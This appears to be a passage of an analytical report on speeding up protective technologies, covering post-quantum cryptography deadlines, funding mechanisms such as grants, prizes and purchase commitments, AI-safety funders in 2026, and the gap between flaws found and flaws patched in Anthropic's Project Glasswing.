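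Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or authorised a payment, are less urgent in one respect. An adversary gains nothing by recording them until a machine exists that can forge them, so the migration only has to finish before that machine arrives. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) simulates the timing for the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum. If they start migrating in 2026, they finish between about 2029 and 2031, years before even an optimistic 2035 date for the quantum computer. The migration finishes too late in only one simulated case, in which the machine arrives early and the start is delayed until about 2033, although a finer search would find others. *Quantum Horizon* attributes the danger to slow governance rather than technical difficulty.

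### How much time is left

Z is the least certain of the three numbers. *Operationalising Post Quantum TLS*, from May 2026, puts the consensus at 10 to 30 years. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) suggests Z may be shorter. It reports that experts' probability estimates have doubled since 2022, and that manufacturers' plans converge on machines with more than 100,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, by the early 2030s. Because physical qubits make errors, the paper estimates that each reliable qubit will need 250 to 1,000 of them, so a machine with 100,000 would have only 100 to 400 reliable qubits. Meanwhile, engineers keep finding ways to break the same codes with smaller machines.

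Governments have responded by setting earlier deadlines. *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) counts 162 milestones in 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep choosing earlier dates. The June order moved the main US federal deadlines for the most important systems from 2035 to 2030 and 2031 (The Hacker News, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the dates for Google and American national security systems. *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures* (2026) gives the British targets from the National Cyber Security Centre, and TechRadar's *The quantum countdown* gives the G7's date.

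| Organisation | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases must resist quantum computers | From 1 January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Initial migration | 2028 |
| Google | Its own migration | 2029 |
| US federal agencies, most important systems | Agreeing on secret keys | End of 2030 |
| United Kingdom | Highest-priority services | 2031 |
| US federal agencies, most important systems | Digital signatures | End of 2031 |
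| G7 | Migration | 2034 |
| United Kingdom | All systems | 2035 |

The United States set an earlier deadline for keys than for signatures, which fits the difference in urgency. Suppose a code-breaking machine arrived at the end of 2035. If an agency had switched at the end of 2030, everything it sent after the switch would be protected, and messages sent just before it would have stayed secret for five years. Under the old 2035 target, messages sent just before the switch would be readable as soon as the machine arrived. If the machine takes 10 to 30 years to arrive, as the consensus estimate suggests, the 2030 deadline would keep the last unprotected messages secret for roughly 5 to 25 years, which is long enough for most commercial secrets but perhaps not for the identity of a spy.

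The deadlines also depend on every part of the migration being finished on time. Both ends of a connection have to support the new encryption, so a bank that upgrades its servers still needs its customers' software to support it too. Organisations have to find out where they use the old encryption and replace equipment that nobody can update. The National Security Agency has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). Bringing the purchasing rule forward costs little compared with replacing such equipment before it wears out.

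The US government is also trying to speed up the technology that creates the danger. On the day of the encryption order, the White House issued another order to promote quantum computing (Willrich, 2026). Promoting it may be reasonable, because quantum computers have peaceful uses and other countries would continue building them if the United States stopped, but it makes a slow migration riskier.

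### When the protection has a common weakness

In November 2026 Anthropic published mathematical results that weaken the theory behind two of the main quantum-resistant cryptography standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM lets computers agree on secret keys, and ML-DSA provides digital signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of problems about module lattices, which are highly structured grids of points in many dimensions. An attack that exploited that structure well enough could break both standards.

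Lattice-based cryptography has not been broken yet. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose members saw Anthropic's results two weeks before publication, explains in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack needs a quantum computer, and that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far out of reach. The results change the estimate of how security grows if designers enlarge each structured component, whereas the current standards keep those components at a fixed size and add more of them. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

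The group expects the attack to improve, but it still recommends continuing the migration. Breaking the encryption now in use would take far fewer quantum resources than the new attack requires, so waiting for a perfect replacement would prolong the larger danger. It also recommends preparing for a failure:

- **Combine schemes with different mathematical foundations.** An attacker then has to break both. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, they would both fail only 0.25 per cent of the time. Two module-lattice schemes would give much less reassurance.
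- **Make each scheme easy to replace.** This is worth most when nobody knows which scheme will fail or when.
- **Standardise more designs, even if they are less efficient.** Otherwise the first standards may become so widespread that there is no practical alternative.

Pairing a new cryptographic scheme with an old one has a more limited benefit. The old scheme protects against a mistake in the new one, but only until someone has a quantum computer that can break the old one.

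AI has helped people both attack one family of defences and choose a better one. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find the attack. The same research strengthened the theoretical case for encryption based on unstructured lattices, which is less efficient but may offer attackers fewer openings. Cryptographers can use the warning only if organisations can switch encryption schemes quickly. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that several AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in use, and that American officials see no immediate, widespread threat.

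Encryption is an unusually favourable case for developing a defence before the threat arrives. Shor showed decades in advance that quantum computers could break widely used public-key encryption, and researchers developed quantum-resistant encryption before anyone had built a machine that could do this. Even so, governments are still rushing to install the new encryption.

### Where the model misleads

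Nobody has measured the hazard rate of an engineered pandemic or a weapon that doesn't exist yet. In the first example, speeding up both parts of the defence reduces the risk from 2.0 to 1.2 per cent if the hazard rate is 0.2 per cent a year, and from 63 to 45 per cent if it is 10 per cent a year. With such a wide range, the model can't be used to estimate how much a project is worth.

The ranking of projects against the same danger is more reliable. Speeding up both parts shortens a ten-year unprotected period by four years, or 40 per cent, whereas laboratory security reduces the hazard by 10 per cent, so speeding them up is better at any constant hazard rate. If the period were fifty years, four years would be only 8 per cent of it, and laboratory security would do slightly more good. When experts can't agree on probabilities or dates, a funder can test each bundle under several assumptions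 and favour one that rarely does badly, instead of calculating a single best answer. Comparing projects against different dangers is harder because it requires the hazard rates.

The model also assumes that protection is complete and immediate. If some hazard remains, improving the defence can, over a long enough time, reduce total risk more than getting it earlier. For example, if protection left a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year, the total risk over the first hundred years would be 30.2 per cent. Getting that protection four years earlier would reduce the total to 25.0 per cent, while halving the remaining hazard would reduce it to 24.4 per cent.

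Rivals are harder to include because they may change both numbers in response to the funder's choice. If a rival learned about the faster defence and brought its weapon forward by three years, the risk in the first example would be 16.5 per cent instead of 11.3, and about three-quarters of the benefit would disappear. An attacker might also strike before the defence arrived. Similarly, in Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, making a weapon safer can persuade a cautious state to deploy it. With encryption, the most obvious reaction is for spies to record more traffic while they still can, which is a reason to migrate the most sensitive systems before announcing a timetable for them.

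Sandbrink and colleagues describe their approach as one way to generate options, which decision-makers should then assess more broadly. It makes sense to use the model in the same way. A funder can use it to spot a missing part of a defence, but someone still has to find out whether money would make that part available sooner.

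## What speeds up a protective technology

Before paying for a missing part of a defence, a funder needs to know whether money would speed up its development and whether somebody else would pay for it anyway. Companies develop a lot of protective technology for profit, but they leave some predictable gaps.

### Why markets provide too little protection

Suppose a device would lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. It would be worth $1 billion a year to the world, but only about 12 cents a year to each of the 8 billion people it protected. Few people would bother to buy so little safety, and anyone who refused to pay would be just as safe once others had paid. Economists call such a device a public good, and companies have little reason to make one.

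Protective technologies that work are also hard to sell, because when no disaster happens, customers can't tell whether the technology prevented it or they were never in danger. A company that spends ten years preparing for a pandemic that never comes may earn nothing.

Even during a disaster, sellers capture very little of the value of protection. In a 2021 article in *Science*, Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues estimated that the capacity to make 3 billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year was worth $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 a course. Governments were paying between $6 and $40 a course. They had good reasons to keep the price low, but a company deciding whether to build another factory would expect to earn at most about $40 a course from it.

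Markets supply protection better when whoever pays for it also avoids the loss. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, for example, Zaremba recalls the fires and electrocutions that followed the opening of Thomas Edison's Manhattan power station in 1882, and credits bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories with helping to make electricity safe. Fire insurers backed that laboratory because they paid for the fire damage. This works for losses that are frequent and small enough to insure, but no insurer could cover the collapse of a civilisation.

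Information can have the same problem as the 12-cent device. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) points out that some scientific datasets of enormous public value may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them.

### Technologies that get cheaper as people buy them

The usual examples of speeding up a technology are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Sandberg thinks each brought its technology forward by at least a decade, but he considers them bad models because a superpower in an arms race spent a noticeable part of its budget on them. He prefers the example of solar power, a substitute technology that improved over decades of mostly peaceful investment.

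The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total number shipped. This regularity, known as Swanson's law, is an experience curve. If the first price is P₀ and cumulative shipments have doubled *n* times since, the price is:

P₀ × 0.8ⁿ

A module that cost $1 when the world had made a million would cost 80 cents after 2 million, 33 cents after 32 million and 11 cents after about a billion. The price halves in about six years if shipments double every two years, and in under five years if a subsidy makes shipments double every eighteen months.

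Early orders lower prices far more than late ones. When the world has made only a million modules, an order for another million brings forward a 20 per cent price cut. After a billion modules, the same order lowers the price by about 0.03 per cent. A funder with a modest budget can therefore noticeably lower the price of a protective product that few people buy yet, but can barely affect the price of one that is already common.

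An experience curve doesn't prove that buying more of a product makes it cheaper, since lower prices also make people buy more. Sandberg lists several possible causes of falling costs, including practice, standard designs and improvements borrowed from similar products. He also mentions survivorship bias, because products that never got cheaper tend to disappear from the record. Some technologies get more expensive as more are built, as nuclear reactors did in France. Experience curves are probably a better guide for mass-produced goods, such as air filters or masks, than for large projects that engineers have to adapt to each site.

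### When the money arrives

Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve. They need a lot of investment before they make much progress, then improve or spread rapidly, then level off. A small early grant may seem to achieve nothing. If ten technologies each need $100 million to take off, a funder who gives $5 million to each could end up with ten unfinished projects.

Research often follows a different curve, in which people learn a great deal from the first studies of a new subject but later studies have to be larger to find anything new. Small grants do well in such research. Sandberg adds that some ideas go undeveloped for a long time because nobody makes the effort. His example is the semaphore, a system for signalling over long distances by sight.

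A funder usually can't tell until later which curve a project is on, but it can ask what the next sum of money would buy and whether the project would be useful if no more money followed.

### Three conditions for a technological fix

Sandberg's list of conditions that favour safemaking technology draws on three conditions that Sarewitz and Nelson proposed for technological fixes in general. Vaccines meet all three unusually well.

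1. The technology itself must contain most of the link between the cause and the cure. A vaccine produces immunity in nearly the same way whoever gives it, whereas a method of teaching children to read depends heavily on the teacher and the school.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by criteria they don't much dispute. Doctors can count infections. Sandberg contrasts this with human enhancement, where people disagree about what would count as an improvement.
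3. Research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists. If a project needs entirely new tools, they may take too long, fail, or be too specialised to spread.

The last condition is a reason to be cautious about ambitious projects, not to reject them all. Somebody has to create a technical core before others can improve it, and vaccines began without one. But a funder facing a deadline should expect more from improving an established technology than from creating a new one.

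### Research grants

A grant pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed, so it can support people who have an idea but no money. Its effect is hard to measure because funders choose promising projects, many of which would have done well anyway.

In a 2017 study, Sabrina Howell compared small companies that officials had ranked just above the cut-off for a US Department of Energy grant with those ranked just below it. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 per cent, and also increased its patents and revenue. Later grants of about $1 million had little effect. Howell thinks the early grants helped because they paid for prototypes, which showed investors whether the technology worked.

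In medicine, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) used quirks in how the US National Institutes of Health rank applications, and found that an extra $10 million of funding led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies. Both studies are good evidence that grants cause additional invention. Neither measured how much protection the inventions provided, and a patent on a treatment may be very valuable or worthless.

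### Prizes

A sponsor who offers a prize pays only for success and doesn't have to guess who will succeed. Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas (2012) studied a century of contests for farm machinery run by the Royal Agricultural Society of England. The prizes attracted many more entrants and seem to have improved the patents of the time. Medals mattered more than money, perhaps because a medal helped sell the machine.

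That explanation would make prizes less suitable for public goods, which have few customers to impress. Prizes also require inventors to fund their own work until they win, and they need a clear test of who has won. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. John Harrison's marine timekeeper performed well on a voyage in 1761–62, but he argued with the judges about the result for years and received his last payment in 1773.

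### Promises to buy

A company that has built a vaccine factory is in a weak bargaining position, because it has already spent the money and buyers can push the price down to the cost of production. A company that expects this may not build the factory. An advance purchase commitment is a binding promise, made beforehand, to buy a product at a set price if it works.

The best-known case is the vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to help buy it for poor countries. They aimed for 200 million doses a year and divided the fund among companies in proportion to the supply each promised. A company that promised 30 million doses a year for ten years, 15 per cent of the target, could earn 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. It received this as $3.50 a dose on top of a normal price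 of no more than $3.50, so it earned up to $7 each on roughly its first 64 million doses. After that it had to keep supplying doses at the normal price.

Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder (2020) reported that more than 150 million children had been immunised under the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The commitment was only partly responsible for this. Two of the three vaccines it covers were nearly finished when it began, so it did more to expand supply than to bring about new inventions. The third, from the Serum Institute of India, arrived about ten years later and was also supported by grants.

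The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020, and its budget grew to about $18 billion by October. The program combined purchase promises with direct funding. The government paid companies to start manufacturing vaccines while trials were still running, and accepted that it might have to throw the doses away. It also backed several vaccines at once.

| Developer | Main US awards in 2020 | US authorisation |
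|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | $1.95 billion, for doses only | December 2020 |
| Moderna | $2.5 billion | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1.5 billion | February 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Up to $1.2 billion | None |
| Sanofi and GSK | Up to $2.1 billion | None |

If each candidate had an independent 40 per cent chance of succeeding in time, the chance of at least one success would have been 64 per cent with two candidates and 95 per cent with six. At $5,800 a course, the money spent on the candidates that failed was well worth it.

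It is harder to say how much time Operation Warp Speed saved. Pfizer finished first without American money for development, although it had a large advance order and its partner BioNTech had German public funding. The method behind the two fastest vaccines also rested on decades of earlier research. Warp Speed is therefore strong evidence that money can speed up testing and manufacturing, but weaker evidence that it can produce an invention on demand. Delivery was also slower than planned. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then.

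### Regulation that creates customers

Governments can also require others to buy a technology. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 required grid operators to buy solar power at a fixed price for twenty years. Households paid for this through their electricity bills, and the larger market helped lower the cost of solar modules worldwide as manufacturers gained experience. The policy looks expensive when judged only by the German emissions it prevented, but much better when the benefit of cheaper modules in other countries is included.

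A ban on the dangerous product can have a similar effect. Eugenie Dugoua compared research on replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals with research on other hazardous pollutants, and found that papers and patents on the replacements rose strongly after the Montreal Protocol. These results suggest that the treaty helped create new substitutes, though some people attribute its success to ones that already existed.

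Regulation costs the government little and can reach owners who would never act voluntarily. But regulators have to define what counts as protection. A rule that names a particular product can keep companies buying it after a better one appears. A rule that comes before the safety tests can lead companies to sell something harmful, as happened with flame-retardant pyjamas in the 1970s. It is usually safer to require a result, such as clean air, and let companies compete over how to provide it.

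### Early access for defenders

When a protective tool already exists, the quickest way to help defenders may be to let them use it before attackers can. Project Glasswing did this for software. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a similar programme, begun in May 2026, that gives vetted developers and US government partners access to a specialised biology model.

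Giving defenders early access to a tool takes few resources because no one has to invent the tool sooner. The advantage lasts only until attackers get a comparable tool, so early access helps most when defenders can act within months. A vaccine developer that has to run clinical trials may gain less than a software company.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) proposes a way to give defenders a more lasting advantage. The lab suggests that some skills, such as detecting attacks and hardening systems, may help defenders more, while others, such as evading detection, favour attackers. It invites researchers to test whether they can train a model to improve at the defensive skills while barely improving at the offensive ones. The idea is still a hypothesis, and each grant is worth at most $50,000 in credits for the company's own training service.

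### Speeding up protective uses of AI

The research group Forethought has made the most detailed proposals for AI. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends advancing tools for forecasting, fact-checking, negotiation, treaty verification, AI safety research and spotting dangerous pathogens. The group accepts that the market will supply most of the valuable applications soon after they become possible, and finds it hard to imagine bringing one forward by decades. The gain might be a few weeks or months for a profitable application, and many months or even years for one that is hard to envision or has few paying customers.

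Small speedups can still matter when AI is improving quickly. Suppose a dangerous capability is due in month 12 and the protection against it in month 15. Bringing the protection forward by four months removes the unprotected period. If the protection were due in month 42, the same four months would only shorten the unprotected period from 30 months to 26.

Forethought's proposals mostly concern the inputs that an application needs:

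- Collect specialised data. Somebody who wants an AI system that helps people avoid serious mistakes could assemble a set of known mistakes. Researchers who hope to automate their field could save working notes and conversations as well as finished papers.
- Build ways to grade performance. Developers can train a system automatically against a good test, and they also like to compete on one. Forethought suggests that a prize for better tests might sometimes achieve more than collecting data directly.
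- Improve the software around a model. This work may be obsolete when the next model appears, but could be worthwhile if it helps during a critical period.
- Influence who gets computing power. As AI does more of the research, the share of computing power that a problem receives will increasingly determine how fast people solve it. Supporters would need to persuade company leaders and governments before the decisions are made.
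- Remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI. An organisation that handles private information may refuse a useful tool until somebody builds a good privacy system to go with it. Other tools need a better interface or a trusted brand.

The proposals for data and grading fit Sarewitz and Nelson's conditions closely, since they would give people an agreed measure of success and something standard to improve. Finding that measure may be the hardest part. A forecasting tool is fairly easy to grade because events prove it right or wrong, but nobody has an equally good test for whether an AI system has given wise advice about an unprecedented situation.

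Some of the tools could also do harm. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small group take power, and that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort others with credible threats. Data that helps automate safety research may also help automate AI research in general. Forethought supports its case with arguments rather than measured results, and the case is strongest for tools with a narrow protective purpose, such as pathogen detection.

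Forethought sees a practical advantage in building protective applications over delaying dangerous ones, because one group can usually build a protective application without asking anyone else, while a delay may require consensus.

### Many funders, good and bad projects

When funders can act alone, one mistaken funder can start a harmful project, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that one funder can also rescue a good project that all the others have wrongly rejected.

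Suppose each funder decides independently and has a 30 per cent chance of backing a given good project and a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly backing a harmful one.

| Number of funders | Good project gets money | Harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 64% |

The good project is much more likely to be funded if there are five funders instead of one. Going from ten funders to twenty barely helps it, because it was already almost certain to get money, but makes the harmful project much more likely to be funded. Having many independent funders is therefore useful for projects that are very unlikely to do harm, but dangerous for riskier ones.

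Funders can treat the two kinds of project differently. If any project with serious potential for misuse needed approval from two of the ten funders, the harmful project's chance of being funded would fall from 40 to 9 per cent, while the good project's would fall only from 97 to 85. Sharing information would also help, provided the funders don't all rely on the same mistaken adviser.

However, one willing funder is enough only if it can cover the whole cost, and a defence with two essential parts needs funding for both. Real funders also talk to the same experts and follow the same fashions. If all ten make identical judgements, the good project's chance of being funded falls back to 30 per cent.

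### Who is paying in late 2026

The largest funding pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to two programmes, one for curing diseases and one for AI resilience, its term for limiting the harm from AI. Newsday reported at the time of the first grants that the foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money.

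OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, mostly community groups. In March 2026, Taylor (2026) announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. In December, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million of it.

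Those totals cover all of the foundation's programmes, and AI resilience is a small part of them. In June, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, about 0.5% of the $25 billion. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* that by then the foundation had also announced $100 million for Alzheimer's research and $250 million for work on AI and the economy. Not all of the resilience money is for catastrophic risk, because the programme covers the effects of AI on young people as well as biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models.

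The foundation could afford much more. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on the foundation's tax filing, which valued its assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5 per cent of their assets a year. For the OpenAI Foundation that would be more than $8 billion, but it is not legally a private foundation. Nearly all of its wealth is OpenAI shares and rights to shares, which are harder to spend than cash.

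Several other large announcements are not cash at all.

| Source | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for defenders of critical services | $1 billion | Subsidised access to security tools, training and technical support |
| British government, for an AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Public money, with no period stated |
| OpenAI, for the same laboratory | £100 million | Computing power, credits and access to models |
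| Anthropic, for the same laboratory | Up to £100 million | Credits, access to models and technical support |

OpenAI's cyberdefence effort, described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), will begin with American water utilities, power grid operators, local governments and community banks. The training and support may help them more than the discount, since many struggle to fix security flaws they already know about. The British laboratory, part of a government package of more than £600 million for AI security, is meant to detect new biological threats early and speed up vaccines and treatments. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported in October that no director, site or start date had been announced.

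Credits are close to what Forethought proposed, which was to steer computing power towards protection. But £100 million of credits probably costs a company less than £100 million to provide, and a laboratory can't use them to pay nurses or build a factory.

Older philanthropies work on a smaller scale with ordinary grants. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) lists biosecurity grants of $250,000 to $6.5 million to organisations such as SecureBio and Blueprint Biosecurity. Entrepreneur First, a London firm that invests in people before they have founded a company, has run a programme for defensive start-ups, inspired by Vitalik Buterin's idea of defensive acceleration. Because the firm buys shares instead of giving grants, its funding suits products with paying customers, such as security software, better than public goods.

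Much of the new money depends on the success of the companies whose technology creates the risk. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the next wave of philanthropy for AI safety was waiting for AI companies to go public. If those shares fell, the budget for protection would shrink, possibly just when a serious accident had shown the need for it. The funders are also less independent than their number suggests, because people who made their money from the same few companies may overlook the same dangers.

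## Software security as a test: finding flaws faster than they are fixed

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, an attempt to give defenders a head start. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to attack them. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software. It also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

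In its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected other companies to have equally capable models soon and thought nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It therefore wanted the most important software repaired before those models arrived, which is differential technology development on a scale of months.

Anthropic has since widened access. Davison reported in June that it was expanding Project Glasswing (*Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). In August, business customers began to receive the results of scans by a newer model, Mythos 5, without direct access to the model (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). By October, Anthropic had merged Glasswing with its programme for security professionals. Todd reports that experts still saw fixing flaws as the bottleneck (*Anthropic Widens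 Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

### From a flaw to an installed fix

A flaw in an open-source project usually goes through five steps before users are safer:

1. The model reads the code, reports a candidate flaw and estimates how serious it is.
2. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists.
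3. Anthropic sends a private report to the project's maintainers. By convention, it publishes the flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner.
4. The maintainers write a patch, test it and release it.
5. Everyone who runs the software installs the patch, including companies that have built the code into their own products.

The slowest step limits how many flaws people repair. Suppose maintainers can patch 5 flaws a week. If a scanner finds 50 a week, the backlog grows by 45. The extra findings could help maintainers fix the worst flaws first, but only if somebody has judged the severity correctly.

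Anthropic ran into this problem within weeks. It wrote in its May update that progress had once depended on how quickly people could find flaws, but now depended on how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them.

### The count in May and the count in November

By 22 May the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them serious (high or critical severity). Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious. They found that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real but only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) were serious. The model had therefore overstated the severity of about three in ten of the real flaws.

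Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws were still waiting for Anthropic to report them.

In November Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, published a much harsher assessment. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings as of 2 November, only 217 of them marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Since VulnCheck's September count, findings had grown by 11,813 and fixes by 15. Garrity wrote that this looked like "a staggering failure".

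Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a misleading repair rate of 0.6 per cent, because most of the 37,966 are candidates that Anthropic has not reported to anyone, and maintainers can't be blamed for not fixing flaws they haven't heard about. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's dashboard and found a higher count of 629 patched flaws. That count includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report.

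| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by reviewers | 1,752, all rated serious by the model | 6,376 |
| Valid, out of those checked | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 serious flaws | 5,087 of any severity |
| Patched | 75 serious flaws | 629 of any severity |

By November, maintainers had therefore patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. The figure for May was 14 per cent, but it covered only serious flaws, so comparing the two doesn't show whether patching became faster or slower. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave the figure of 629 on 30 November.

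The 94.2 per cent measures how often reviewers agree that a flaw is real, so it could reach 100 per cent even if nobody repaired any of the flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains that the figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix.

### Why so few patches?

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still less than 90 days old. Some maintainers had probably released patches without announcing them, so those patches weren't in the count. Anthropic was also adding work to an already overloaded security system.

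By November the first reason no longer applied to flaws reported in May, whose 90 days had ended in August. The second reason proved important, since the ledger marked only about a third of the known patches as fixes. But even by the higher count, nearly 4,500 reported flaws had no known patch. Some of those reports were recent and some will prove mistaken, but a backlog of that size is good evidence for the third reason.

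In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the whole account and called the project a fantastic public relations move. He complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details people needed to check its claims. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Some entries in its ledger contain only a cryptographic fingerprint of the report, which outsiders can check after disclosure to confirm what Anthropic had found and when. But a fingerprint doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, so Schneier's objection is still partly valid. Anthropic also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's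 simulated multistep attacks. This is evidence that Mythos is good at attacking systems, but Schneier was disputing a somewhat different skill.

### Repairs that the public count misses

The ledger covers only the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects, so it omits any that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products.

Those repairs could easily outnumber the public ones. While testing Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser, more than the 217 fixes in the entire ledger. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic security product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes their speed largely to these companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. This is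 consistent with Mosk's finding that large American firms with early access fixed more flaws before attackers exploited them.

Outsiders can therefore measure the part of Glasswing that seems to have gone worst, but they have to rely on the companies' own accounts of the part that seems to have gone best. Anthropic and its partners want the project to look successful, and Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck ended its critical post by advertising its own products.

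Garrity also tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. He takes this as a reason to doubt that the flaws are useful to attackers. But attackers never exploit most catalogued flaws, whoever finds them, and the number would also be low if the flaws were fixed before attackers could use them.

### The volunteers who write the patches

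Much commercial software contains open-source code that unpaid volunteers maintain. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, describes the strain on the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many of the JavaScript projects behind modern websites. Its team for cataloguing security flaws paused all operations except watching for emergencies from 17 September to 6 October. The team followed the example of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool whose maintainers had taken a break in the summer, and invited other projects to join the pause.

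No emergency came, but September was still the team's busiest month so far, with 34 flaws published before the break began. By late October it had published 146 in 2026, compared with three in all of 2025. People worldwide had added 86,430 flaws to the main public catalogue by 25 October, more than twice as many as by the same date in 2025.

The 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic are about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, so ending Glasswing would do little to relieve maintainers in general. Its reports can still heavily burden a particular software project, especially when they are wrong.

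Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in May that he and his colleagues had spent hours examining five supposedly confirmed flaws from Mythos and were left with one, of low severity. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the results he gave in November for a later batch of 34. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine still needed assessment. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made in public, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

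The accuracy of reports strongly affects how much time a volunteer spends per real flaw. Suppose each report takes two hours to assess. If 90.6 per cent are valid, the volunteer spends 2.2 hours per real flaw. If only 6 out of 25 are valid, as with the curl reports assessed by November, the volunteer spends more than 8 hours. Curl may not be typical, since people have examined its code closely for many years and the obvious flaws are probably gone.

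Anthropic has a shortage of reviewers too. In October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of over 29,000 candidate flaws. The new service sends unreviewed reports directly to projects that ask for them. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That restriction matters because the service moves verification from a wealthy company to the maintainers. A well-staffed project may gladly take on this work to hear about flaws sooner, but an overloaded one would just have a longer queue of reports to check.

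### Shorter deadlines for repair

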